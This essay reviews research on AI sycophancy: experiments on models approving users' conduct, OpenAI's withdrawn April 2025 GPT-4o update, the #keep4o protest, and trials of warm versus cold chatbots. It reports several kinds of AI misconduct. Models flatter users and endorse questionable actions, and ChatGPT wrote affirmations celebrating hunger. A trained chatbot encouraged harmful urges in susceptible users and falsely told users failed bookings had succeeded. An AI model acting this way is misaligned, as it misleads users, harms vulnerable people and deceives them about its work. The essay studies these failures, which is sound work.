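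The researchers then had another 391 people discuss a situation of their own with either a sycophantic or a neutral AI. The sycophantic AI did best at validation, which the first group had considered less important from an AI. Its average validation score was higher than the scores about three-quarters of the other group gave the neutral AI, but its score for practical advice was not detectably higher than the neutral AI's.

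Averages like these hide strong disagreement. In *I had nobody to turn to* (2026), a paper on LGBTQ+ people's use of chatbots for health and relationship advice, some participants called chatbots "pandering" or "too pro-me". Others valued having somewhere to vent or feel affirmed. One of them said that looking for affirmation within the LGBTQ community could mean running into transphobia. Such affirmation may be what the person needs, in which case it isn't sycophancy.

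### How often AI takes the user's side

In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023), Sharma, Tong and colleagues analysed existing human ratings and found that raters were more likely to prefer an answer that matched the user's views. They also found that people, and the reward models trained on their ratings, sometimes preferred a well-written answer that agreed with a user's mistake to a correct one.

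That work mostly concerned claims someone could check. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) studied approval of the user's actions and self-image, which it calls social sycophancy. An AI can approve of a user while contradicting them. For example, if a user says "I think I did something wrong", the reply "You did what's right for you" disagrees with the user's statement but approves of what they did.

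Cheng and colleagues gave 11 models 3,027 requests for personal advice that people had already answered, either in popular Reddit comments or in professional advice columns. An AI grader marked whether each answer explicitly approved of what the user had done or planned to do. The main measure leaves out answers that did neither:

endorsement rate = explicit approvals / (explicit approvals + explicit disapprovals)

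AI models affirmed users 87% of the time on average, according to the counts in Cheng and colleagues' 2025 preprint, while humans did so 39% of the time. The models' rate was more than twice the human one, a difference of 48 or 49 percentage points. The published summary says that AI affirmed users "49% more often" than humans did, and Scientific American's *AI chatbots are suck-ups, and that may be affecting your relationships* accordingly describes a model as 49 percent more likely than a human to affirm the user's view. A rate 49% higher than the human one would be only about 58%.

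The same counts show where the difference comes from:

| Adviser | Approved | Disapproved | Did neither | Endorsement rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humans | 12% | 19% | 68% | 39% |
| Average of the 11 models | 25% | 3% | 72% | 87% |

Most answers took no clear position. The models approved about twice as often as people did and, more strikingly, almost never disapproved. Mistral-7B and Qwen explicitly approved no more often than people did, but still had endorsement rates of 77% and 83% because they so rarely disapproved.

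Cheng and colleagues also used 2,000 posts from r/AmITheAsshole, a Reddit forum where people describe a dispute and ask whether they were in the wrong. The researchers chose posts whose top comment said yes, and the models sided with the poster 51% of the time. This is weaker evidence of favouritism than it seems, because the models had to pick one of two verdicts and random guessing would have sided with the poster half the time. The human rate is 0% only because of how the researchers chose the posts. Testing the models on posts whose top comment backed the poster would help to separate favouritism from poor judgement.

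The last test used 6,560 sentences about questionable behaviour, such as copying a former supervisor's signature onto a document. When the models took a position, they approved of the behaviour 47% of the time, ranging from 22% for Qwen to 71% for DeepSeek.

Shaoshuai Meng of Peking University questioned the human comparison in a letter to *Science*, *Social calibration of sycophantic AI* (2026). Meng argued that highly rated comments from strangers may not show how people behave in real relationships, and that humans flatter each other too. In their reply, Cheng and colleagues agreed that no single comparison is ideal, because people use the same AI as an adviser, an editor, an assistant and a neutral outsider. They had chosen people with no stake in the dispute because users often see AI as neutral, and they got similar results with paid crowdworkers. They left open whether friends would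 take the user's side more often.

Friends may well approve as readily as an AI does, but I think strangers are the better standard. People in Ibrahim and colleagues' survey wanted validation mainly from those close to them, so an AI that approves as readily as a friend would give them something they hadn't especially asked for.

### Three experiments on personal conflicts

Cheng and colleagues next tested how approval affects people, in three experiments with 2,405 participants. In two of them, people imagined being the poster in one of four disputes from the Reddit forum. In one dispute, a man announces his wife's pregnancy at the home of his sister-in-law, who had miscarried three weeks earlier. Participants then read a reply that said either that they were in the wrong or that they weren't. One experiment also varied whether the reply sounded warm or machine-like, and the other varied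 whether the researchers attributed it to an AI or a person.

In the third experiment, 800 people recalled a conflict from their own lives, such as leaving a sibling out of a party, and discussed it with GPT-4o for eight rounds. Hidden instructions told the model to treat the user's actions either as reasonable and morally acceptable or as unreasonable and morally unacceptable.

Afterwards, participants rated on a scale from 1 to 7 how right they had been. The averages below are calculated from the differences Cheng and colleagues report. The last column compares participants who got approval with those who got disapproval.

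| Experiment | Belief in being right after disapproval | After approval | Difference | Difference in willingness to repair the relationship |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined dispute, tone varied | 3.3 | 5.3 | +62% | −28% |
| Imagined dispute, source varied | 3.6 | 5.1 | +43% | −21% |
| Real conflict, live chat | 4.2 | 5.2 | +25% | −10% |

People who got approval ended up at about the same level each time. The effect was smaller in the live chat mainly because people who heard disapproval conceded less when the conflict was their own. Willingness to repair the relationship, which covered apologising, making things better and changing their own behaviour, differed between the two groups in the live chat by about half a point on the 7-point scale.

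In the imagined disputes, participants also wrote a letter to the other person. About 75% apologised or admitted fault after the disapproving reply, compared with 50% after the approving one. Writing a letter is closer to real behaviour than giving a rating, but nobody sent the letters. Under the instructions in the preprint, participants had to explain why they were in the right or in the wrong, and the reply they had just read had already given them an answer.

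One possible reason for the effect is that the approving model raised the other person's perspective in fewer than 10% of its live chat messages, much less often than the disapproving model did.

Participants nevertheless preferred the approving AI. In the tone experiment and the live chat, they rated its answers 9 to 15% higher for quality, trusted it 6 to 9% more, and were 13% more inclined to return to it with similar questions. That inclination is itself a stated preference, because nobody had to come back. The comparison still holds if people exaggerate their future use equally after approval and disapproval, but only data on actual return visits could confirm it.

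### Approval compared with what

Cheng and colleagues did not include a neutral condition. In the live chat, both versions of GPT-4o had a fixed verdict before the user typed anything, one in the user's favor and one against. The researchers had also deliberately sought ambiguous conflicts, in which reasonable people could support either side, so the disapproving model was no more honest than the approving one. Participants preferred an AI that always defended them to one that always condemned them, but they might have liked a fair assessment better than either.

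There was also no neutral condition, so it is unclear whether approval made people more stubborn or disapproval made them more conciliatory. Cheng and colleagues explain that when they tried neutral replies, people often took them as approval.

Ibrahim and colleagues did include a neutral AI. They had GPT-4o write an ordinary reply and then removed any validating language from it in a second step. In an additional study of 1,099 people discussing conflicts, the sycophantic AI, compared with the neutral one, did not make people blame the other person more or make them less willing to see that person's side. Some of the harm that Cheng and colleagues attribute to sycophancy may therefore be the lack of a benefit that people get from being challenged. The evidence isn't conclusive, because the two teams measured different attitudes, and people may have taken the neutral AI's replies as approval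 too.

The comparison is relevant to the AI that people were using at the time. Cheng and colleagues gave the same conversations to the ordinary GPT-4o and GPT-5, and both approved of users at rates much closer to the sycophantic version's than to the critical version's.

This also helps reconcile the results with *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, in which people slightly disliked a chatbot more sycophantic than the ordinary one. People may prefer approval to condemnation without wanting more approval than they already get. Participants in that study also preferred the newer GPT-5.2 to GPT-4o, but not because it was more sycophantic.

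Researchers at MIT's Initiative on the Digital Economy suggest that people with little confidence or expertise may benefit from relying more on an agreeable AI, while people who already rely on AI too much may not.

### Agreement mistaken for objectivity

People may want an honest outside opinion but misjudge whether an AI is giving them one. If so, they give high ratings to an AI that agrees with them because they trust it, not because they want flattery.

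The most direct evidence comes from Rathje, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence*. According to Tech Policy Press' *What Research Says About AI Sycophancy*, people discussed polarising topics such as gun control with a chatbot instructed to validate their beliefs, one instructed to challenge them, or one given no special instructions. People saw the validating chatbot as unbiased and the challenging one as highly biased, though both had instructions to take a side. Talking to the validating chatbot also made their views more extreme and more certain.

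Cheng and colleagues report that participants frequently called the sycophantic AI "objective", "fair" or "honest". But in the preprint, only 7% of people who had talked to the approving AI mentioned objectivity when they wrote about the experience, compared with 8% of those who had talked to the disapproving one. Participants seem to have been about equally poor at noticing that either AI was one-sided, although many may have had a view on this and not written it down.

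Stanford's account of the study (2026) gives one reason people miss sycophancy. The models rarely told users outright that they were right, and tended to use neutral, academic language instead. One user had pretended to his girlfriend for two years that he was unemployed. The model called this "unconventional" and attributed it to "a genuine desire" to understand the relationship beyond money. However, this can't explain the results for the imagined disputes, because the approving replies there plainly told people they weren't in the wrong.

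In the experiment that varied the source, approval had a stronger effect on people who saw the adviser as more objective. It is unclear which caused which, because the researchers measured perceived objectivity and did not assign it. People may have seen the adviser as more objective because its reply convinced them.

It doesn't take vanity to mistake agreement for good judgement. Suppose someone is 70% sure that they were in the right. They think an adviser is equally likely to be a good judge, who reaches the correct verdict 90% of the time, or a poor one, who is right half the time. The adviser agrees with them. The chance that a good judge would agree is

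0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.1 = 0.66

and the chance that a poor judge would agree is 0.5. The probability that this adviser is a good judge therefore rises from 50% to

0.66 / (0.66 + 0.5) = 57%

If the adviser had disagreed, the probability that the adviser is a good judge would have fallen to 40%. This reasoning is sound if advisers say what they think. But if the alternative to a good judge is a flatterer who always agrees, agreement should lower that probability to 0.66 / (0.66 + 1), or about 40%. The person mistakenly overlooks the possibility that the AI would have agreed with anyone.

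But misjudgement can't be the whole explanation. In Ibrahim and colleagues' choice experiment, people who preferred the challenging AI were more likely than those who preferred the sycophantic one to say that it gave the most objective advice. Many who picked the sycophantic AI may have wanted to feel understood, without believing it was objective.

Rathje and colleagues' results also suggest that people enjoyed the sycophantic chatbot because it validated them, but that their views became more extreme because it presented the facts one-sidedly. In principle, an AI could therefore acknowledge someone's feelings and still give them both sides.

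### Flattery that people notice

If people reward flattery partly because they don't recognise it, they should reward it less when it is obvious. Cheng and colleagues' experiment on tone offers slight evidence for this. The warm replies sounded like a close friend, with greetings and reassurance. The table shows the preprint's estimates of how much approval changed participants' answers, compared with disapproval in the same tone, on scales that ran up to 7.

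| Measure | Effect of approval, machine-like tone | Effect of approval, warm tone |
|---|---|---|
| Intention to return | +0.83 | +0.26 |
| Quality of the answer | +0.64 | +0.22 |
| Trust in the AI's competence | +0.47 | +0.09 |
| Trust in the AI's integrity | +0.61 | −0.02 |
| Belief in being right | +2.07 | +2.00 |
| Willingness to repair the relationship | −1.34 | −1.55 |

When the AI's tone was warm, its approval improved people's opinion of it much less, but affected their judgement of the dispute about as much as before. These estimates are imprecise, and only the difference in trust in the AI's integrity remained statistically significant after Cheng and colleagues corrected for testing several outcomes.

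Part of the reason is that people responded well to warm criticism. An AI that told them they were wrong, but offered to be honest "as a friend would", earned about as much trust in its integrity as one that warmly took their side. In the letter that Simanaitis (2026) quotes at length in *Consequences of A.I. Sycophancy*, Meng also warned that making AI less sycophantic could make it seem less empathetic and put people off using it. These figures suggest that a developer could avoid much of that effect by having the AI disagree kindly.

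*Be Friendly, Not Friends* (Sun and Wang, 2026) reports an experiment with 224 people. Adapting to the user's opinions made a reserved chatbot seem more genuine and raised trust in it, but made a friendly chatbot seem less authentic and lowered trust.

However, noticing flattery doesn't always put people off. In CIP's survey, people more prone to delusional thinking were more likely to turn to AI to validate beliefs that those around them had dismissed. They were also more likely to feel patronised by the AI's support and suspicious of it. These correlations are moderate (0.37 to 0.39), but they suggest that some people seek validation from AI without fully believing it.

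A cleaner test would vary agreement without varying accuracy, which is difficult with personal conflicts because nobody knows the right answer. *The supply and demand of AI sycophancy*, a registered experiment, instead uses multiple-choice questions, which have known answers. When a participant's answer is wrong, one version of the AI repeats it 45% of the time and the other 25%. Both versions are equally accurate overall, so if people preferred the first, they would be rewarding agreement itself.

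## The GPT-4o update of April 2025

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, and withdrew it within days because it flattered people too much. At the time, about 500 million people used ChatGPT each week. The update was a commercial release, unlike the experiments above, and OpenAI had favourable evidence from users before releasing it.

### How OpenAI built and tested the update

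OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the company tests many small changes to a model separately, then combines them and tests the result. The reinforcement learning stage uses several reward signals, which cover whether an answer is correct, helpful, safe and consistent with the Model Spec, and whether users like it.

The April update combined fresher data, changes to memory and a new reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down reactions. OpenAI had reason to expect the signal to help, since a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong.

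Before a launch, OpenAI runs automated tests of skills such as mathematics and coding, as well as safety tests, mostly for harm by malicious users. Experienced staff also talk to the model in what the company calls a "vibe check". In an A/B test, OpenAI then gives the new version to a small number of users and checks their thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, their choices between answers and how much they use it. None of the tests required for a launch measured sycophancy, although the Model Spec already discouraged it.

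### What the thumbs reward changed

OpenAI believes that the changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It has not published the weights, so the numbers here are invented to show how this might happen. Suppose the primary signal scores a flattering answer 0.2 lower than a plain one, the thumbs signal scores it 0.4 higher, and the total reward is a weighted average of the two. The last column uses the formula from the first section, with β at 0.1 and a model that initially flatters people half the time.

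| Weight on thumbs | Reward for flattery | Flattering answers after training |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | −0.20 | 12% |
| 20% | −0.08 | 31% |
| 50% | +0.10 | 73% |

The primary signal's own scores are the same in every row. It just counts for less as the thumbs count for more.

Meta ran a real version of this comparison with the "Love" reactions described earlier. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, the rewards for helpfulness and safety had fixed weights of 0.7 and 0.3. Adding a reward for predicted Love reactions, with a weight of 0.1, increased Love reactions from real users by 9.7% and lowered the model's helpfulness score by 4%. A weight of 0.3 increased Love reactions by 28% and lowered helpfulness by 16%. The model trained with the 0.3 weight also said "bye" about four times as often as the original, sometimes in every reply, because people tend to leave Love reactions at the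 end of a conversation.

A thumbs-up may not express a taste for flattery. *CharacterFlywheel* (2026), a report on chatbots for Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger, describes how users typically gave a thumbs-up at the end of a chat, where flattery and pleasantries are common. They often left useful clarifying questions unrated and rated only the final answer. A reward model could therefore learn to favour flattery even if users gave the thumbs-up out of gratitude for earlier help.

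It is uncertain how much of GPT-4o's behaviour came from users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI first blamed too much focus on short-term feedback, in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, published on 29 April. In a longer account on 2 May, it said that each change had looked beneficial alone but that several may have contributed in combination, and it called this an early assessment.

### Launch and withdrawal

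Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) interviewed more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees for the New York Times article *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*. Four of them said users in the A/B test preferred one candidate's answers and were more likely to come back to it daily. This candidate was known internally as HH. But the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone thought HH felt off. It was too eager to keep the conversation going and validated users in over-the-top language.

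In OpenAI's milder account, some testers felt the model was slightly off, but sycophancy "wasn't explicitly flagged" in hands-on testing. According to three employees, though, the team had created a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy. Both accounts could be true if the discussion never became a formal objection. If the employees are right, OpenAI's problem was that people noticed the sycophancy but couldn't stop the launch.

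OpenAI went ahead with the update because the users who tried it had liked it, and later called this decision "the wrong call". The testers were right in this case, but it's hard to say how much weight their impressions deserve in general, because OpenAI hasn't reported how often testers had similar doubts about updates that turned out fine.

The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. Users soon posted examples of absurd praise. *The User Is Always… a Genius!* describes a user who claimed to have sacrificed three cows and two cats to save a toaster from a runaway trolley. ChatGPT told the user that this wasn't wrong. Another user, pretending to have an eating disorder, asked for affirmations that celebrated hunger, and ChatGPT wrote them.

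By Sunday 27 April, OpenAI had decided that the model's behaviour was unacceptable, and it changed the model's standing instructions that night. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that the restored version, from late March, was one of the updates that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had called "too sycophant-y and annoying". OpenAI kept it because it was better at mathematics, science and coding than earlier versions.

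OpenAI then promised to let concerns about a model's behaviour block a launch, even when they rest on testers' impressions and the A/B results look good. It also said it would add sycophancy tests, let volunteers try updates early and give more weight to long-term satisfaction. The last change would help only if OpenAI measured satisfaction well. Users had also been more likely to return to HH each day, so a developer who used return visits to measure satisfaction could have made the same mistake.

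### Earlier experiments with simulated users

Five months before the update, researchers had warned about training on user feedback. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained small models on positive and negative feedback from users simulated by other AI models. In one setting, users told a therapy chatbot about harmful urges, such as a temptation to take drugs. Some users gave positive feedback when the chatbot encouraged these urges. Their background descriptions suggested that they were gullible or too dependent on the chatbot, while other users' descriptions suggested independence.

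Even when only 2% of users were susceptible, the chatbot learned to encourage harmful behaviour in them and to give the others appropriate advice. This would barely change an average over all users. The trained models also often scored about the same as before on standard tests for sycophancy and toxic language.

The obvious remedies had mixed results. In the therapy setting, adding safety data did little, even when it made up three-quarters of the training data. In another setting, the chatbot learned to tell users that their booking had succeeded when the booking tool had failed. When Williams and colleagues used another AI to remove harmful conversations from the training data, the chatbot no longer learned to lie about bookings, but it started talking users out of their trips.

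The researchers designed the simulated users to reward harmful advice, so these experiments can show what training does with such feedback, but not how many real people would give it. The chatbot could also tell users apart by their descriptions, which a real chatbot might not be able to do.

In *Lowering the Bar for Everyone*, Zhang, Xie and colleagues (2026) trained a small model on the reactions of simulated users, up to half of whom secretly wanted to hear that they had done nothing wrong. The researchers then tested the model on 1,000 posts from r/AmITheAsshole, half of them by people the forum had judged to be at fault.

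Without validation-seekers in training, the model approved of 34 to 36% of the at-fault posters, about the same as before. Each 10-percentage-point increase in the share of validation-seekers raised that rate by 3 to 4 points. Adding them lowered the model's standard for everyone, since it also approved of blameless posters more often and could still tell the two groups apart about as well as before.

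Asking for honesty barely reduced the rise in approval of at-fault posters. Across the runs in which a quarter or half of the users wanted validation, approval rose by 13 points when these posters made no request and by 11 points when they asked to be told if they were wrong. But when the model was given each user's goal during training, it approved of validation-seekers at least 96% of the time, whether or not they were at fault, and became stricter with at-fault posters who had other goals. Williams and colleagues had found a similar pattern.

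The April update looks more like the case with hidden goals, since ChatGPT flattered even people who were mocking it. But the update also changed ChatGPT's memory, and a model with more information about its users can more easily treat them differently from one another. OpenAI said that memory sometimes made the effects of sycophancy worse, though it had no evidence that memory broadly increased sycophancy.

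### The protest to keep GPT-4o

On 7 August 2025, OpenAI launched GPT-5, which was less validating, and removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT. Willison (2025), a programmer who blogs about AI, noted that OpenAI provided no transition period. Many users complained that the new model was cold, and some said they had lost a friend. According to TechRepublic's *OpenAI Reinstates GPT-4o Amid Subscription Cancellations*, others said they had stopped paying.

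Altman gave way the next day, saying that subscribers to the $20-a-month Plus plan could keep GPT-4o and that OpenAI would watch usage to decide for how long. By 12 August it was back for all paying users, with a promise of "plenty of notice" before any future removal. A fault may have caused some of the anger, since Altman also said that the system for choosing between versions of GPT-5 had broken on the first day and made GPT-5 seem "way dumber" (Willison reproduces the post).

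OpenAI had withdrawn the April update months before the protests, so the protesters weren't asking for that version back. *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (Lai, 2026) analysed 1,482 English-language posts with the hashtag #keep4o from the first nine days of the protests. About 27% expressed attachment to GPT-4o as a companion, and 13% described relying on it for work or other practical tasks. One person had named their chatbot Rui and wrote, "Without the 4o, he's not Rui."

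Some people objected to losing the choice of model. Posts that mentioned this were nearly twice as likely as others to talk about users' rights (27.7% compared with 14.9%). Someone who objects to a forced switch may have no strong view on how warm an AI should be.

Wu (2026), in *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles*, followed the hashtag until March 2026 and collected 61,846 posts. An AI model sorted the 22,879 posts that gave a reason for keeping GPT-4o or opposing its removal, with up to two reasons for each:

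| Reason | Share of posts |
|---|---|
| Trust, emotional support or an ongoing relationship | 36.7% |
| Conversational style and quality of answers | 30.6% |
| Users' rights and fair treatment | 29.2% |
| No equivalent replacement | 28.2% |
| Wider social and ethical concerns | 25.2% |
| Personal support and a history of working together | 11.4% |

These are shares of posts, and the collection averages about ten posts per account, so committed campaigners count for more. The categories also don't include agreement or praise, so it's impossible to tell how many people wanted the sycophancy itself. They may instead have valued GPT-4o's warmth, and the experiments in the previous section suggest an AI can be warm and still disagree.

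*Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026) uses research on AI companions to interpret the protest as grief over a lost attachment rather than a rational assessment of lost capability. That interpretation fits many of the posts, but not those from people who had built their work around GPT-4o or wanted to choose their own tools.

OpenAI had commercial reasons to listen. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that in October 2025 Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, told staff that the safer model wasn't connecting with users. His message linked to a memo whose goals included increasing daily users by 5% by the end of the year.

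### The 0.1% who still chose it

On 29 January 2026, OpenAI (2026) announced that it would retire GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February. It said only 0.1% of users still chose the model each day. People had told the company they needed more time to move tasks such as creative brainstorming to another model, and that they preferred GPT-4o's conversational style and warmth. OpenAI said it had since improved the personality of its newer models and added controls for warmth and enthusiasm. Posts under #keep4o peaked around the retirement.

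The 0.1% figure probably understates how many people liked GPT-4o, because free users couldn't choose it, whatever they preferred. If, say, one user in twenty paid for ChatGPT, 0.1% of all users would be 2% of those who had the option. ChatGPT had about 800 million weekly users in late 2025, so even 0.1% could be 800,000 people.

Paying users also had to select GPT-4o instead of the default, and people rarely change defaults. Altman had said in August that the share of Plus users who used a reasoning model each day rose from 7% to 24% after GPT-5 arrived, which Willison took as a sign that few had ever used the old model menu. Still, most people who could have chosen GPT-4o didn't want it enough to select it every day.

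### One person's gap or a disagreement between users

The signals pointed in different directions at different stages, but they also came from different people.

| Stage | Signal | Who gave it | What it favoured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the April launch | A/B test | A small sample of users | The update |
| Before the April launch | Expert judgement | Some of OpenAI's testers | Caution |
| After the April launch | Public complaints | Vocal users | Withdrawal |
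| August 2025 | Protest and reported cancellations | Users attached to GPT-4o or to having a choice | Bringing GPT-4o back |
| January 2026 | Daily choice of model | All users, though only some had the option | Newer models |

OpenAI has not shown that the people who rewarded flattery were the same people who later complained about it, so the April update is not clear evidence of a gap between what people say they want and what they reward. If one in ten thousand of OpenAI's 500 million weekly users had complained in public, that would have been 50,000 people, enough for an uproar even if most users liked the update.

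Some people probably did change their minds. They may have enjoyed a compliment at first but grown irritated after hearing it many times, or valued it less once screenshots showed that everyone gets the same one. OpenAI admitted that it had overlooked how people's use of ChatGPT develops over time, which fits this explanation. To test it, the company would have to follow the same users for several weeks and compare their early thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings with their later opinions.

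In August there was less sign of a gap within individuals. People who campaigned for GPT-4o and went back to it when they could were choosing what they said they wanted, but they disagreed with other users. *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (2026) describes Reddit users who reacted to sycophancy by using ChatGPT only for practical tasks and no longer for conversation. These users would give few thumbs-up or thumbs-down ratings in emotional conversations, where flattery is most common, so a model trained on those ratings would learn mainly from people who still had such conversations.

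## Companionship and dependence over weeks of use

Some people who protested when OpenAI removed GPT-4o said they had lost a friend. Their posts can't show that a warmer model makes people more attached, because people who wanted a friend may have picked GPT-4o for that reason. Testing this requires assigning people to warmer or colder models and following them for weeks.

*Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025) reports two randomised trials with 3,534 people. The researchers wanted to separate liking, the pleasure someone gets from an experience, from wanting, the drive to seek it again. The distinction comes from research on addiction. Liking and wanting usually go together, but a gambler may feel driven to keep playing long after it has stopped being fun. For AI, ratings are mostly evidence of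 liking, while return visits are mostly evidence of wanting.

### How the researchers adjusted warmth

Kirk and colleagues use "relationship-seeking" to describe a model that jokes, expresses feelings, claims to have lived through things, confides in the user and acts as if it cares about the relationship. They produced this behavior with a steering vector rather than a written instruction because users can often persuade a model to ignore its instructions.

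When a language model processes text, each of its layers represents the text as long lists of numbers, called activations. A steering vector is another list of numbers, which the researchers add to the activations at one layer:

new activations = original activations + λ × steering vector

They collected about 16,000 pairs of replies, each with one relationship-seeking and one relationship-avoiding reply. They then used a computer to search for a vector that made the relationship-seeking replies more likely when added and less likely when subtracted. The multiplier λ (lambda) sets the strength and direction of the effect. At 0 the model, Llama 3.1 70B, behaves normally. At +1 it is at its warmest and most sociable, and at −1 it is cold and formal. The trials used λ values of −1, −0.5, 0, +0.5 and +1.

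The steering vector was hard to override. When test messages asked for a change of style halfway through a conversation, the steered model's relationship-seeking score moved by less than 0.25 points on a 10-point scale, while the scores of models given only written instructions moved by about 4 points.

However, it also changed how sycophantic the model was. Between λ = −1.5 and λ = 1.5, a slightly wider range than the trials used, the model's score on sycophancy tests rose from 36.9% to 88.6%. People with a warmer model therefore probably got more flattery and agreement too, and the trials can't separate their effects from those of warmth.

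### A month with a warm or a cold model

In the main trial, 2,028 UK adults, recruited to match the census on age, gender and race, signed up to talk to one version of the model for 5 to 10 minutes every weekday for four weeks. The researchers also randomly assigned them to discuss either their emotional lives or UK policy, and gave half of them a model that remembered earlier conversations. In the other trial, 1,506 people had a single session and answered more questions a month later.

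The table compares the two warm versions with the two cold ones in the four-week trial. All the scales run from 0 to 100.

| Measure | Warm versions compared with cold |
|---|---|
| How engaging the AI was | +7.4 |
| How likeable it was | +5.4 |
| How helpful it was | +0.2 |
| Feeling understood by it | +10.3 |
| Sadness that the week's conversations were over | +6.0 |
| Relying on it | +2.7 |
| Seeing it as more of a friend than a tool | +14.5 |
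| Likelihood of seeking AI companionship in future | +5.8 |

People enjoyed the warmer versions more, but the difference in how helpful they found them was indistinguishable from zero. Ibrahim and colleagues found something similar when they compared sycophantic and neutral AI.

The warm versions' lead over the cold ones in engagement ratings also shrank, from 11 points in the first session to 4 by the twentieth. Kirk and colleagues attribute this about equally to people getting used to the warm versions, whose ratings fell by 0.17 points per session, and coming to enjoy the cold versions more, whose ratings rose by 0.19. The cold versions' ratings perhaps rose because people stopped expecting small talk.

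People found the moderately warm version (λ = 0.5) most appealing, and the warmest one less so. Kirk and colleagues compare this to the "uncanny valley", the discomfort people feel around robots that look almost human. They also had GPT-4.1 score the warmth of 100 models released between 2023 and 2025. The typical 2025 model was about as warm as Llama at λ = 0.3, and models had been getting warmer by almost a point a year on a 10-point scale. Developers therefore seem to be approaching the most appealing level of warmth. We would expect this if ratings were driving the trend, since training on ratings made models more relationship-seeking in PRISM-X, but Kirk and colleagues did not test the cause.

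### Whether people wanted it more

Each Friday, participants rated how much they agreed that they felt sad the week's conversations were over. Kirk and colleagues call this separation distress and use it as their main measure of wanting. It rose by an average of 1.9 points a week across all versions of the AI, and somewhat faster for warmer ones. Meanwhile, participants felt less and less understood, and this decline was also faster for warmer versions.

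The rise in separation distress is weaker evidence than the fall in enjoyment. It came mainly from the final week, when people were about to lose the AI for good, so the question meant something slightly different to them. Sadness at losing the AI is also not quite the same as a drive to go back to it. Participants couldn't show that drive by using the AI more, because the researchers set the schedule and paid them £12 an hour to keep to it.

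To get evidence from behaviour, the researchers told participants at the end that the servers would shut down, and let them either say goodbye to the AI or finish immediately. Their pay was fixed, so saying goodbye took extra time for no extra money. In the four-week trial, 44% said goodbye. Separation distress averaged 65.6 among those who said goodbye and 35.9 among those who finished immediately. The odds of saying goodbye were twice as high after a month as after a single session, so ordinary politeness is unlikely to explain all the goodbyes. However, the researchers did not randomly assign people between the single-session and four-week trials.

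People were not significantly more likely to say goodbye to the warm versions than to the cold ones. Goodbyes were most common with the moderately warm version but also fairly common with the coldest, and 15.8% of the people who said goodbye to the coldest felt worse about it afterwards. The goodbye task is therefore better evidence that repeated contact builds attachment than that warmth builds it.

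The effect on people's intentions is clearer. After a month with a warm version, people said they were 5.8 points more likely to seek companionship from AI in future. Discussing emotional topics instead of policy had a larger effect, of 7.5 points. A month after a single session, neither effect was detectable.

These intentions are stated preferences, and the trial shows that using an AI can change them. If people spend a year with warm chatbots and then say in a survey that they want warm chatbots, their answers will be sincere, but the chatbots will have created some of the demand, so a developer can't treat a survey of existing users as an independent check on what the product has been rewarding.

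### How many people showed signs of dependence

Averages could hide a small group who became dependent, so Kirk and colleagues also estimated whether each person's liking and wanting rose or fell over the month.

| | Wanting rose | Wanting fell |
|---|---|---|
| Liking rose | 45.2% | 13.8% |
| Liking fell | 23.0% | 18.1% |

The paper describes the 23.0% of people who came to want the AI more while liking it less as showing signals of dependency formation. That label is too strong, because the classification depends only on whether each trend went up or down, however slightly. Wanting rose for 68.2% of people and liking fell for 41.1%, so the group is also smaller than the 28% or so expected if the two were unrelated. In general, people who liked the AI more also wanted it more.

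The differences between randomly assigned groups are more informative. For every 23 people given a warm version instead of a cold one, one extra person showed the pattern, which implies a rise from about 21% to 25%. Among people who discussed emotional topics with a warm version, one extra person in 11 showed it, compared with people who discussed policy with a cold version. Warm conversations about emotional topics are the closest to how people use companion apps.

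### No lasting benefit from warmth

People's mood was about 2.5 points better after talking to a warm version than to a cold one, but this benefit shrank over the month. Participants also answered standard questionnaires on depression, anxiety, loneliness, well-being and social connection before and after the trial. Warm and cold versions had the same effect on emotional health, within a margin of error of 0.05 standard deviations, and the difference in their effects on social health was too small to distinguish from zero. If warmth improved mental health within the month, the improvement was very small.

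Both groups in that comparison used AI, so it can't show whether four weeks of AI is better or worse than none. Kirk and colleagues' only evidence on that comes from comparing the two trials. People who discussed emotional topics for a month ended up with about the same emotional health as people who had a single session, while people who discussed policy ended up slightly better off. The researchers suggest that emotional conversations with AI may replace something more beneficial without doing direct harm. That is plausible, but the differences are under a tenth of a standard deviation, and slightly different people may have signed up for each trial.

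### Why ratings and usage both overstate approval

The figures on engagement show how a rating from one session can mislead. The warm versions' advantage over the cold ones was roughly

advantage in session n = 11 − 0.36 × (n − 1)

where 0.36 is the fall in ratings of the warm versions plus the rise in ratings of the cold ones. This gives 11 points in session 1, 7.8 in session 10 and 4.2 in session 20. A developer who collected ratings only from first conversations would overestimate the advantage at the end of the month by a factor of more than two and a half. Preference training usually relies on exactly that kind of rating. The warm versions were still ahead after 20 sessions, though, so the early ratings exaggerated the preference without getting its direction wrong.

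Counting return visits would not necessarily fix this. Suppose someone talks to a chatbot every evening, and each week they enjoy it a little less but feel sadder at the thought of stopping. Their ratings would slowly fall while their usage stayed the same, and a developer who watched only usage would conclude that nothing had changed.

Design can also increase usage without an equal increase in benefit. In a four-week trial by OpenAI and MIT, Fang, Liu and colleagues (*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, 2025) asked 981 people to talk to ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day and randomly assigned them to text, a neutral voice or a more expressive voice. People with the expressive voice averaged 6.2 minutes a day, compared with 4.4 for text.

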